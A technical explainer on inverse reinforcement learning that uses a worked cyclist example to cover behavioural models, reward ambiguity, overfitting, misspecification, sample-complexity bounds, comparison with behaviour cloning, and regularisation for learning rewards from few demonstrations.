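# Inverse reinforcement learning from few demonstrations: overfitting, long-term and multiple objectives, and the cost of updating rewards

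## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and where error enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward function. A driver merging onto a busy freeway, for example, has to match the speed of the traffic while keeping clear of the cars ahead and behind. Arora and Doshi (2018) use this case in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show how much tuning a hand-written reward needs. Recordings of people merging are far easier to obtain. The survey also describes a well-known early application in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the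 pilot's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

How much to trust a reward inferred from only a few demonstrations depends on what the inference assumes and how it can fail.

### A small decision process

IRL usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent seeks a policy with a high expected return, where the return is

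R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

so a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value.

A cyclist's ride to work has three states: home, park and office. From home, the cyclist can take the main road and reach the office in one step, or go through the park and reach it in two. Arriving gives a reward of 10, riding in traffic gives −3, and all other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, the road is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the park is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy goes through the park. For a less patient cyclist with γ = 0.6, the road is still worth 7 but the park is worth only 6, so the best policy takes the road.

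A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. For example, it might record that someone at home turned into the park, rode on once in the park, and then arrived. The recording does not include rewards or a discount factor.

### From behaviour back to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines it as finding a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper's two motivations are acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

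Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces the demonstrator's actions. Most algorithms use one of three models, which Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse side by side in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All three build on the value of an action, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For the patient cyclist at home, Q* is 7 for the road and 9 for the park.

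*Perfect optimality* means that the demonstrator only takes actions with the highest Q*. A cyclist who takes the road on two mornings in ten therefore fits the model only if the two routes are worth exactly the same.

*Boltzmann rationality.* The demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

P(a in s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

A larger β means less noise. With β = 1, the cyclist takes the park with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷), or about 88 per cent.

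In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy (randomness) of the policy's action probabilities in the current state and α is a weight. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, but with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q that includes future entropy bonuses. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend on the past but not on later events.

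The two noisy models agree about the cyclist, because the park offers no further choice, but they differ where routes branch. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model predicts that a driver will take each path a third of the time. The Boltzmann model predicts an even choice at the first fork, so the driver would take the separate path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If a real driver takes all three equally often, the Boltzmann model can fit this only by assuming that the driver dislikes the separate path, which may not be true.

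### Maximum entropy IRL step by step

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most IRL algorithms as an iterative procedure with two coupled steps. Maximum entropy IRL is a good one to learn the pattern from. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ, where φ lists measurable facts about a step (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and θ holds the unknown weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the causal version, which amounts to this loop:

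1. Guess the weights θ.
2. Solve the inner loop: find the policy that maximises reward plus entropy bonus under the current θ. The method is ordinary value iteration with the maximum over actions softened, so that V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) and Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state.
3. Run that policy forward and add up the discounted features it is expected to collect.
4. Subtract these totals from the average totals in the demonstrations, and move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.
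5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the totals match.

Suppose the cyclist's recordings cover ten mornings, two of them on the road, so the demonstrations average 0.2 units of traffic per morning. The arrival reward is fixed at 10, γ at 0.9 and α at 1, and the algorithm learns only θ, the weight on traffic. With θ = 0 the road is worth 10 and the park 9, so the policy takes the road 73 per cent of the time and meets 0.53 units more traffic per morning than the demonstrations. A step of size 1 moves θ to −0.53, and the road's share falls to 62 per cent. The next step moves θ to −0.95. The loop settles at −2.39 rather than the true weight of −3, because at −2.39 the policy takes the road on exactly a fifth of mornings, as the cyclist did in the recordings.

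If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with equal totals for those features earn equal returns, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes a reward of this form when learning a task from an expert. Under that assumption, a learner that matches the expert's feature totals performs as well as the expert, even if the weights it infers are wrong.

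Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 algorithm on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. Learning drivers' preferences therefore predicted their routes better than assuming they only want to save time. The gap between the two learned models was small but statistically significant, at 1.5 percentage points, even though they can infer different preferences from the same driver. Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so neither model's inferred weights could be checked against them.

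The 2008 version also has a weakness when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a sure two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands on −100. The non-causal formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small fixed penalty. For a low enough γ, it therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. The causal version removes this error but needs the transition probabilities in step 2. That step is a full planning problem that must be solved again after each change of weights, and it accounts for much of the computation in IRL.

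### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as inputs and actions as outputs, and fits a policy by supervised learning. For the cyclist, it yields "at home, take the park 80 per cent of the time". It needs no behavioural model or inner loop, and the policy may be sufficient if the world stays the same.

The argument for inferring a reward is that it can in principle carry over to new dynamics, while a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained in, a contrast drawn in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the council closes the park and opens a canal path that reaches the office on the third step. The cloned rule gives no guidance here. Under the learned reward, the road is worth 10 − 2.39 = 7.61 and the canal is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the canal is the better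 choice. The cyclist would also choose the canal, even though the learned weight is off by a fifth.

Adversarial methods fall between the two. They train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner trains to fool it. In adversarial IRL, which Gleave and Toyer derive from the maximum entropy approach, the discriminator contains the reward estimate, so training the learner until it is indistinguishable from the expert produces both a policy and a reward estimate.

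### Ambiguity, overfitting and misspecification

A learned reward can be wrong for three reasons, which people often confuse because all three produce wrong reward values. They need different remedies, and more demonstrations fix only one of them.

**Reward ambiguity** means that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so it explains any demonstration if we assume perfect optimality. Any traffic weight below −1 also explains the cyclist's rides through the park, however many we observe, because it makes the park the better route.

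The noisy models do better because they draw information from how often the demonstrator takes the worse action. Under a zero reward, the cyclist would choose either route from home with equal probability each morning, and the recordings rule that out. But they cannot rule out potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any route the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. For the cyclist, suppose Φ is 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Entering the park now earns 4.5, and arriving at work from the park earns 5 instead of 10. The park route is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as before. Under the new reward, though, the cyclist values being in the park and cares only half as much about getting to work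 by that route.

Skalse and Abate prove that for Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy demonstrators, shaping accounts for nearly all the ambiguity in the reward. The rest comes from moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the reward is much more ambiguous, and except in a world with one state and two actions, the demonstrations do not generally determine how the demonstrator would rank suboptimal policies.

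Shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour if the environment and γ stay the same. But with γ = 0.6, the impatient planner chooses the road under the original reward (7 against 6) and the park under the shaped one (7.5 against 7). Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. After any change in the discount factor, however slight, or in the transition function, some reward that fits the old data perfectly can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. (The result on discounting excludes worlds where actions don't affect what happens next.) This is the worst case over all rewards that fit, and an algorithm may well find a better one, but the demonstrations alone don't guarantee that it has.

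Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied demonstrators who follow an entropy-regularised policy. They showed that actions recorded for the same reward under two distinct discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Recordings from a second environment may therefore help more than many further recordings from the first. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards which agree on everything observed may still recommend different actions in states the demonstrator never enters, and repeating the same trajectories will not show which reward is right.

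**Overfitting** means fitting accidents of the demonstrations, and more data does help with it. The cyclist with a true weight of −3 takes the road on 12 per cent of mornings on average, but ten mornings may contain two road rides, one, or none. Two road rides give the estimate of −2.39 found above, and one gives −3.20. With none, the demonstrated traffic total is zero, which no finite weight can match, so the loop keeps lowering θ forever. The fitted reward then describes a person who would do anything to avoid traffic. In 28 per cent of ten-morning samples there are no road rides, compared with about three in a million hundred-morning samples. Sample-size bounds address how fast such errors shrink in realistic problems with many features and states.

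**Misspecification** is a false assumption in the model, and more data of the same kind makes the wrong answer more precise. Suppose the analyst assumes γ = 0.6 when the cyclist's own γ is 0.9. Under that assumption the park is worth only 6, so the analyst overestimates the cyclist's aversion to traffic when explaining why they usually take the park. With unlimited recordings the estimate converges on −6, twice the true figure. That estimate still predicts the correct split of future mornings, 12 per cent road and 88 per cent park, so more recordings of the same commute would not reveal the error.

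Real demonstrators depart from the standard models in several known ways. Most IRL work assumes that people discount exponentially and are indifferent to risk, but Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature reporting that people discount hyperbolically (steeply for short delays, gently for long ones) and respond to risk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even work which models human error usually treats the person's policy as fixed over time. That assumption fails when the person is still learning the task, because their policy changes between attempts.

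### Two uses of a learned reward

How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is for. In imitation, it is used to produce a policy that does what the demonstrator does, or does it as well. It can also be used to state what the demonstrator wants, so that someone can act on it in situations the demonstrator never faced or weigh it against other aims. According to Skalse and Abate, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help with imitation, but they must be as faithful as possible when the goal is to understand an agent's motives.

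The analyst's wrong discount factor does no harm in imitation, because its error cancels the error in the learned weight. A planner that uses the weight of −6 with the same wrong γ reproduces the cyclist's habits exactly. If the park then closes, the only alternative to the road is a steep street that also takes one step but carries an effort penalty of 5. The cyclist would prefer the road, which is worth 7 compared with 5 for the steep street. Under the learned reward the road is worth only 4, so the planner recommends the steep street. Correcting γ at this point does not help, because both routes take one step and discounting does not affect the comparison.

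The overfitted reward behaves in much the same way. A policy that never takes the road differs from the cyclist's on about one morning in eight, when the cyclist was taking the worse route anyway. But as a statement of preference, the reward implies an unlimited aversion to traffic, which would justify climbing any hill, however steep, to avoid the road.

A machine that is supposed to serve a person's aims must meet the harder standard of inferring that person's preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not at first know what that reward is. The robot gains little from copying the human's commute if it has misjudged what the human would give up to avoid traffic.

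Skalse and Abate prove exactly which errors the Boltzmann model is robust to under each standard. If the reward only has to yield the right optimal policy, in the same environment and with the correct γ, the model is robust to any pattern of mistakes in which the demonstrator takes every action at least some of the time and the best ones most often. If the reward has to rank all policies as the demonstrator would, which is closer to what "preferences" means, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which just rescales the whole reward.

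## How many demonstrations are needed

The cyclist at home makes one choice, so ten recorded mornings give ten observations of it. In an environment with more states, the same number of recordings is spread more thinly, and the analyst may have no observations from most states. This matters less if the analyst can use behaviour in one state to infer something about the others.

### States the demonstrations never reach

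Suppose a world has 100 states and the analyst has N state-action pairs, each from a state picked uniformly at random. Each pair misses a given state with probability 0.99, so the expected share of unseen states is 0.99ᴺ.

| Pairs recorded | States never seen | States seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 31% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 15% |

With random picks, it takes about 520 pairs on average to see every state at least once. Real demonstrations usually cover fewer states than the same number of random picks, because consecutive steps lie close together and people repeat their routes. Three hundred steps of the same commute may cover only a dozen states.

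What remains open in an unseen state is easiest to see for a perfectly optimal expert. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, set out the form that every reward compatible with such an expert must take:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − ζ(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and the two terms containing it amount to potential shaping. ζ is a penalty that is zero for every action the expert takes in s and zero or more for the rest. In a state that appears in the demonstrations, the analyst knows that the recorded action is among the best, but not how much worse the others are. In an unseen state, the analyst does not know which action is best. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) assume that the expert takes each action equally often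 in unseen states. If the expert is optimal, this implies that all actions in those states are equally good, which the demonstrations do not show.

Recordings of less skilled people can measure the penalties, whereas more recordings of the same expert only fill in unseen states. If an expert turns left at a junction, an amateur turns right, and the analyst knows that the amateur's return is at most ξ below the expert's, then turning right cannot be much worse than turning left. Poiani and colleagues show that such demonstrators can shrink the set of compatible rewards considerably if they behave differently from the expert and are nearly as good. However, the analyst has to know ξ in advance, and estimating the smaller set is statistically harder than estimating the original one.

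### A guarantee for rewards with few features

If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, a recording from one state is informative about every other state that shares its features. Abbeel and Ng prove a guarantee for this case. They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the learner knows the transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return is within ε of the expert's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

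m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 10 features and γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. The formula requires about 12,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's return with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the permitted error raises that to about 48,000.

The figure is so large because every step of the proof allows for the worst case. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m bounded numbers can stray from its expectation, whatever their distribution. It therefore covers even a demonstrator whose feature totals jump between the minimum and the maximum from one demonstration to the next. If the totals vary a tenth as much, about a hundredth as many demonstrations give the same accuracy. The proof then requires all k totals to be accurate at once, each to within ε/(2√k), so that the policy is good enough even if every total is off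 by the full margin. The result also holds for any weights, including weights that make the worst-estimated feature the only one that matters.

Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, an agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each region. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. In practice, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance, and even fewer were needed when the algorithm knew in advance which regions carried any reward.

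In another experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. A single two-minute recording was enough for the algorithm to reproduce each style, judging by eye, but not to find out what the driver wanted. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other cars. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. Read as preferences, these weights mean that the driver would rather leave the road than change lanes. Nothing in the recording supports that ranking, because it contains no driving outside the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

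Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), improve the formula by removing the factor k in front:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Because ε′ is at most a third of ε, 18 in effect replaces 2k. This reduces the number of demonstrations required by only a tenth for 10 features, but for 100 features the number falls from about 166,000 to 15,000. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows whether each feature is good or bad. An analyst who doesn't know has to enter each feature twice, once with each sign, which cancels the reduction in the 10-feature example. Syed and Schapire believe the better count also holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If it does, the gain comes from a tighter proof rather than a better algorithm.

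Knowing the signs of the reward weights can replace demonstrations. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make that policy look worst relative to the expert's. They tested this in a driving simulator with a "bad" expert, who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied the expert's 2.23 collisions per second, whereas the game-based algorithm had none. With no expert at all, the game-based algorithm drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. That policy is sensible, but it comes from the analyst's opinion of good driving, which the bad expert, who presumably wanted the collisions, did not share.

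All these figures assume known transition probabilities. If the learner must also estimate those probabilities from the demonstrations, the number of demonstrations that Syed and Schapire show to be sufficient grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Lower bounds and what they count

The formulas above give numbers that suffice. A lower bound gives a number below which every method fails on some problems. The lower bounds for IRL are on different quantities, so they are not directly comparable with each other, and they are not numbers of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's sense.

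Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and must estimate the transition probabilities from one observed trajectory. They construct a family of problems with n states and two actions. The problems differ slightly in where the second action leads, and each needs a different reward to make the expert's policy optimal. Any method picks the wrong problem at least half the time if the trajectory is shorter than a threshold of order n log n, about 47 steps for 100 states and 800 for 1,000. Metelli and colleagues describe this threshold as a number of trajectories, but the theorem counts the steps in a single one. In simulations with seven states, all five IRL methods tested recovered a correct reward less than half the time when the sample size was near or below a related bound,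 and they improved only when it was well above that bound.

The main result of Metelli and colleagues also takes the expert's policy as known. It counts queries to a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. With S states, A actions and H steps, recovering the whole set of compatible rewards to accuracy ε takes a number of queries of order

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

None of these queries is a demonstration. They are the cost of learning how the world works.

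An appendix to the same paper reverses the assumptions. The learner knows the dynamics, may ask what the expert does in any state, and counts those observations. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one observation per state is enough. If the expert mixes between actions, the learner has to discover every action that the expert ever takes. Under perfect optimality, even an action that appears once in a hundred visits must be exactly as good as the usual one. Let p be the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action that it uses at all. When the policy does not change over time, the learner needs at least

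S ln(1/δ) / (4 ln(1/(1 − p)))

observations on the hardest problems. With 100 states and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 710 for p = 0.1 and 7,450 for p = 0.01. As p approaches zero the number goes to infinity, so without some known minimum for p the problem is unlearnable.

Leaving out a rare action doesn't hurt a policy learned by imitation, because that action is only as good as the others the expert takes. However, the learner may wrongly infer that the expert dislikes the omitted action. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, which the theorem rules out. A learner that assumes perfect optimality would conclude that these mistaken actions are as good as the optimal ones.

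### Comparison with behaviour cloning

A common argument for IRL is that it learns from fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning. Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* that cloning was widely used long before it had much theory behind it. The early evidence therefore came from experiments.

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simple cloners on the large grid. The first copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each of the 64 regions. IRL approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than any of them, but the comparison favored it. It had the exact transition probabilities, an exact planner, and features that matched the true reward perfectly. It also had only 64 weights to learn, while the first cloner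 needed an action for each of 16,384 cells. The region-based cloners never reached the expert's level, because no single rule per region can express the expert's policy.

There is also a theoretical argument based on how errors build up over time. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand in states the expert visits, and a task lasts 100 steps, each worth up to 1. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the clone would lose up to 0.1 per run on average. But a mistake may take the clone somewhere the expert never went, where it has no data and may keep making mistakes until the end. It can then lose the reward for all the remaining steps, which raises the expected loss to about 5. In general, with an error rate of e over T steps, the expected loss can reach about eT²/2, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the loss. A planner with a learned reward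 and a model of the world can work out how to get back on course.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reply to this argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that the quadratic growth arises largely because earlier analyses measured error one step at a time. For cloning that maximises the probability of the recorded actions over whole trajectories, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the run if the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range. If every step has its own reward, the loss grows linearly with the length.

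In a simplified case, an expert always does the same thing in the same state, and a learner chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If a candidate would depart from the expert in at least one run out of ten, the chance that it agrees with the expert in all 160 recorded runs is at most 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about one in 20 million. Even with a million candidates, the probability that at least one such candidate matches the expert in every run is below 5 per cent. The length of a run does not affect the calculation, because a longer run also gives more chances to detect a bad candidate.

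The calculated number of demonstrations does depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which helps to explain the result on the grid. For a cloner that can choose any of four actions in each of 16,384 cells, the same calculation gives about 216,000 demonstrations. Using one rule for each region leaves far fewer candidates, but Foster and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, and here it is not. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, even a learner that can question the expert during training cannot do better in general.

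A long task is therefore not enough reason to expect IRL to need less data than cloning. IRL saves demonstrations when the reward is much simpler than the policy and the learner has a good model or simulator of the world, but it has to plan repeatedly in its inner loop. Cloning can't replace IRL for learning the demonstrator's preferences, however little data cloning needs.

### Deciding when to stop

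General bounds are too loose to show whether an analyst already has enough demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns by demonstration to lift patients from their beds. The hospital would first want a limit on how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best policy for the expert's unknown reward.

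A worst-case limit assumes that all the weight falls on whichever feature the robot matches least well, even if the demonstrations make such a reward very unlikely. Brown and Niekum consider only rewards that are plausible given the data, and report that their bound needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a stopping rule:

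1. Start with a probability distribution over feature weights, and update it on the demonstrations using the Boltzmann model.
2. Draw many reward functions from the updated distribution, and find the policy that is optimal for the most probable one.
3. Under each sampled reward, compute that policy's regret: the return it loses compared with the optimal policy. Divide by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random.
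4. Sort the regrets and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th. To allow for sampling error, take a slightly higher value: with 1,000 samples, about the 961st instead of the 950th.
5. Stop if this value is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise ask for another demonstration.

Trinh and colleagues tested the bound on a grid of 25 cells with four features. The bound was high after one or two demonstrations, as it should be, and close to zero by five or six. In almost all the worlds they generated, the true regret lay below the bound. In their discrete test worlds, a demonstration is a single optimal action in a randomly chosen state. Six demonstrations leave about 78 per cent of the 25 cells unseen, so features shared between cells made up for most of the missing coverage.

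Trinh and colleagues compared the Bayesian rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row, and the other when the policy correctly predicts a few held-out demonstrations. Both can stop too early if the demonstrator keeps showing the same easy case, since the policy will stay the same and its predictions will be right. The Bayesian rule would still show that the weights are uncertain. They also found that a robot needs fewer demonstrations if it can choose the states in which to ask for them. In a user study, their method reached the performance people wanted without requiring perfect demonstrations.

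The rule's reliability depends on its model. The simulated demonstrators acted optimally for a reward built from features the robot already knew, so the bound's accuracy in those tests is little evidence that it would hold for a demonstrator who cares about a feature the robot doesn't know. The rule also measures regret in a particular environment, and it can be satisfied long before the demonstrator's preferences are clear.

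The cyclist example shows how wide that gap can be. Suppose the analyst knows that β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and starts by treating every traffic weight from −10 to 0 as equally likely. If the cyclist takes the road on two of ten mornings, the park is the better route with 98 per cent probability. Always taking the park therefore has zero regret at the 95th percentile, so the analyst can stop recording under the rule. Yet the weight could still plausibly be anywhere from −4.5 to −1.1. Now suppose the park closes and the alternative to the road is a hilly street, which takes one step, like the road, but has an effort penalty of 2.5. The probability that the cyclist would prefer the hill is 51 per cent. A planner using the most probable weight, −2.39, would choose the road, and the 95th percentile of its regret is about 1.65 units of return, so the same rule would now require more recordings.

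## Fitting a reward to few demonstrations without overfitting

An analyst who cannot get more demonstrations can still limit which rewards the algorithm is able to fit. The cyclist's reward had one unknown weight, so ten unlucky mornings could only push that weight too high or too low. A neural network that takes in camera images could also learn to reward the colour of the sky. Every remedy for this replaces missing data with an assumption, and the assumption may be false. (Planning over a shorter horizon while learning is one such remedy.)

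### How accidental differences become rewards

Maximum entropy IRL and adversarial methods both reward whatever distinguishes the expert's trajectories from the learner's. When there are few trajectories, many of these differences are due to chance.

Suppose there are 5 expert and 5 learner trajectories, with irrelevant yes-or-no features that behave like coin flips, such as whether a cloud was in view at the start. A feature separates the two sets perfectly if it is "yes" for all the expert's runs and "no" for all the learner's, or the reverse. This happens in 2 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Among 1,000 independent features, about two on average will separate the sets perfectly, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. With 50 trajectories of each kind, the probability for each feature is 2/2¹⁰⁰, so in practice none will.

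The larger sample gives much less protection if the discriminator can combine features. A weighted sum of 1,000 random features can almost always separate 100 trajectories, however they are labelled, because it has ten times as many weights as trajectories. A linear discriminator with 45 parameters has a 50% chance of separating 90 randomly labelled trajectories and practically no chance of separating 500.

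*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes a discriminator that did this. The researchers collected 100 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm lifting a red block, with two irrelevant blocks also on the table. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, misclassifying them as the learner's behaviour. The robot could not change the blocks' starting positions, so the reward taught it little about lifting, and it earned about 30 points out of a possible 200. It did much better when the researchers started its runs from the block positions in the demonstrations, which confirms that the positions were the problem.

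The problem can get worse as the learner improves. At first, lifting the block distinguishes the expert from the learner. Once the learner can lift it too, only accidental features distinguish them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that the policy then starts to optimise those features and moves further from the expert's behaviour.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

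Using a short list of named features makes the reward less likely to fit coincidences in the demonstrations, but it assumes that the list contains everything the demonstrator cares about. If the cyclist avoids the road because of exhaust fumes and the list contains only traffic, the fitted reward will penalize traffic instead. It will predict the commute well until the city switches to electric cars, when it will keep penalizing traffic even though the fumes are gone.

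A language model can help choose the features. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot arm that carries a mug past a person, a table and a laptop. The state is 19 numbers. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant. Training then adds random noise to the other numbers, one at a time, and penalises the reward model if its output changes. This method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a model that received the instruction only as an extra input.

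The method's weakness is that the language model can mark numbers wrongly. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, and about half of those it marked as relevant were not. The penalty tolerates some mistakes because the reward model can still use a number wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. Deleting the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly, probably because it removed information that the reward needed.

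*State-only rewards* depend on the state the agent reaches and ignore the action. They require learning fewer values, and they rule out most potential shaping, which depends on two successive states. Using them assumes that the demonstrator cares about where they are and not how they got there. The cyclist breaks this assumption, because the road and the park both lead to the office and the traffic penalty comes from the ride. If the analyst fixes the reward for arriving at 10, a state-only reward can fit the preference for the park only if the park is worth 3. The park route still beats the road by 2, so the predicted commute is the same. But if the park closes and the three-step canal path opens, the road is worth 10 and the canal 8.1 under the state-only reward, which therefore favors the road, the route the cyclist would avoid.

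Leaving out actions doesn't prevent memorisation either. The discriminator that memorised the block positions saw only states.

### Penalties and priors

Instead of excluding features, the analyst can make extreme rewards costly. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon built this into adversarial imitation in 2016. In the form given by Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, the algorithm looks for the reward r that maximises

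(expert's return under r) − (highest return plus entropy of any policy under r) − ψ(r)

The last term, ψ, is a convex penalty on the reward. If the reward can take a separate value for every state and action, a learner without this penalty will reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, including patterns that arose by chance. The penalty keeps the reward at its default except where changing it improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the added penalty.

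The most common choice is a squared penalty, θ²/(2s²) for a single weight. It has the same effect as a Bayesian prior that treats θ as normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. For the cyclist with no road rides in ten mornings, the unpenalised weight fell forever. The penalty gives a finite answer, but which answer depends heavily on s:

| s | Weight after 10 mornings, no road rides | Weight after 100 mornings, 12 road rides |
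|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.24 | −2.75 |
| 3 | −4.05 | −2.96 |
| 10 | −6.09 | −2.99 |

The true weight is −3. The analyst's choice of s hardly matters after a hundred mornings, but after ten it largely determines the result. Keeping the whole distribution, as the Bayesian stopping rule does, shows how uncertain the weight is, but the distribution still depends on the prior.

A general-purpose penalty also cannot distinguish an accidental feature from a real preference. If two features always occur together in the demonstrations but only one matters, a squared penalty splits the weight evenly between them. Żołna and colleagues point out that an accidental feature is often easier to detect than the relevant one, in which case a stronger penalty makes the problem worse. They tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, but it failed when the irrelevant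 blocks were present. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), however, reports some benefit from adding noise to the expert's data, which helped training converge, especially with few examples.

Żołna and colleagues had more success with a penalty aimed at accidental differences between the expert's frames and the learner's. They took the first ten frames of each run, before the robot or the human had done anything useful, and penalised the discriminator whenever it could tell the two apart. The robot's score rose from about 30 to about 180. Both scores depended on randomly distorting the images during training, without which the new method scored only about 10. The method assumes that the early frames contain the misleading differences and nothing about the task, so it would miss a difference that appears only halfway through a run.

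### When every demonstrator gets a separate reward

Penalties become essential when the demonstrations come from people of different skill. Standard IRL treats them as one expert and learns a policy that does only as well as their average. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is shared and εᵢ is that person's bias. It also estimates how consistently each person chooses good actions.

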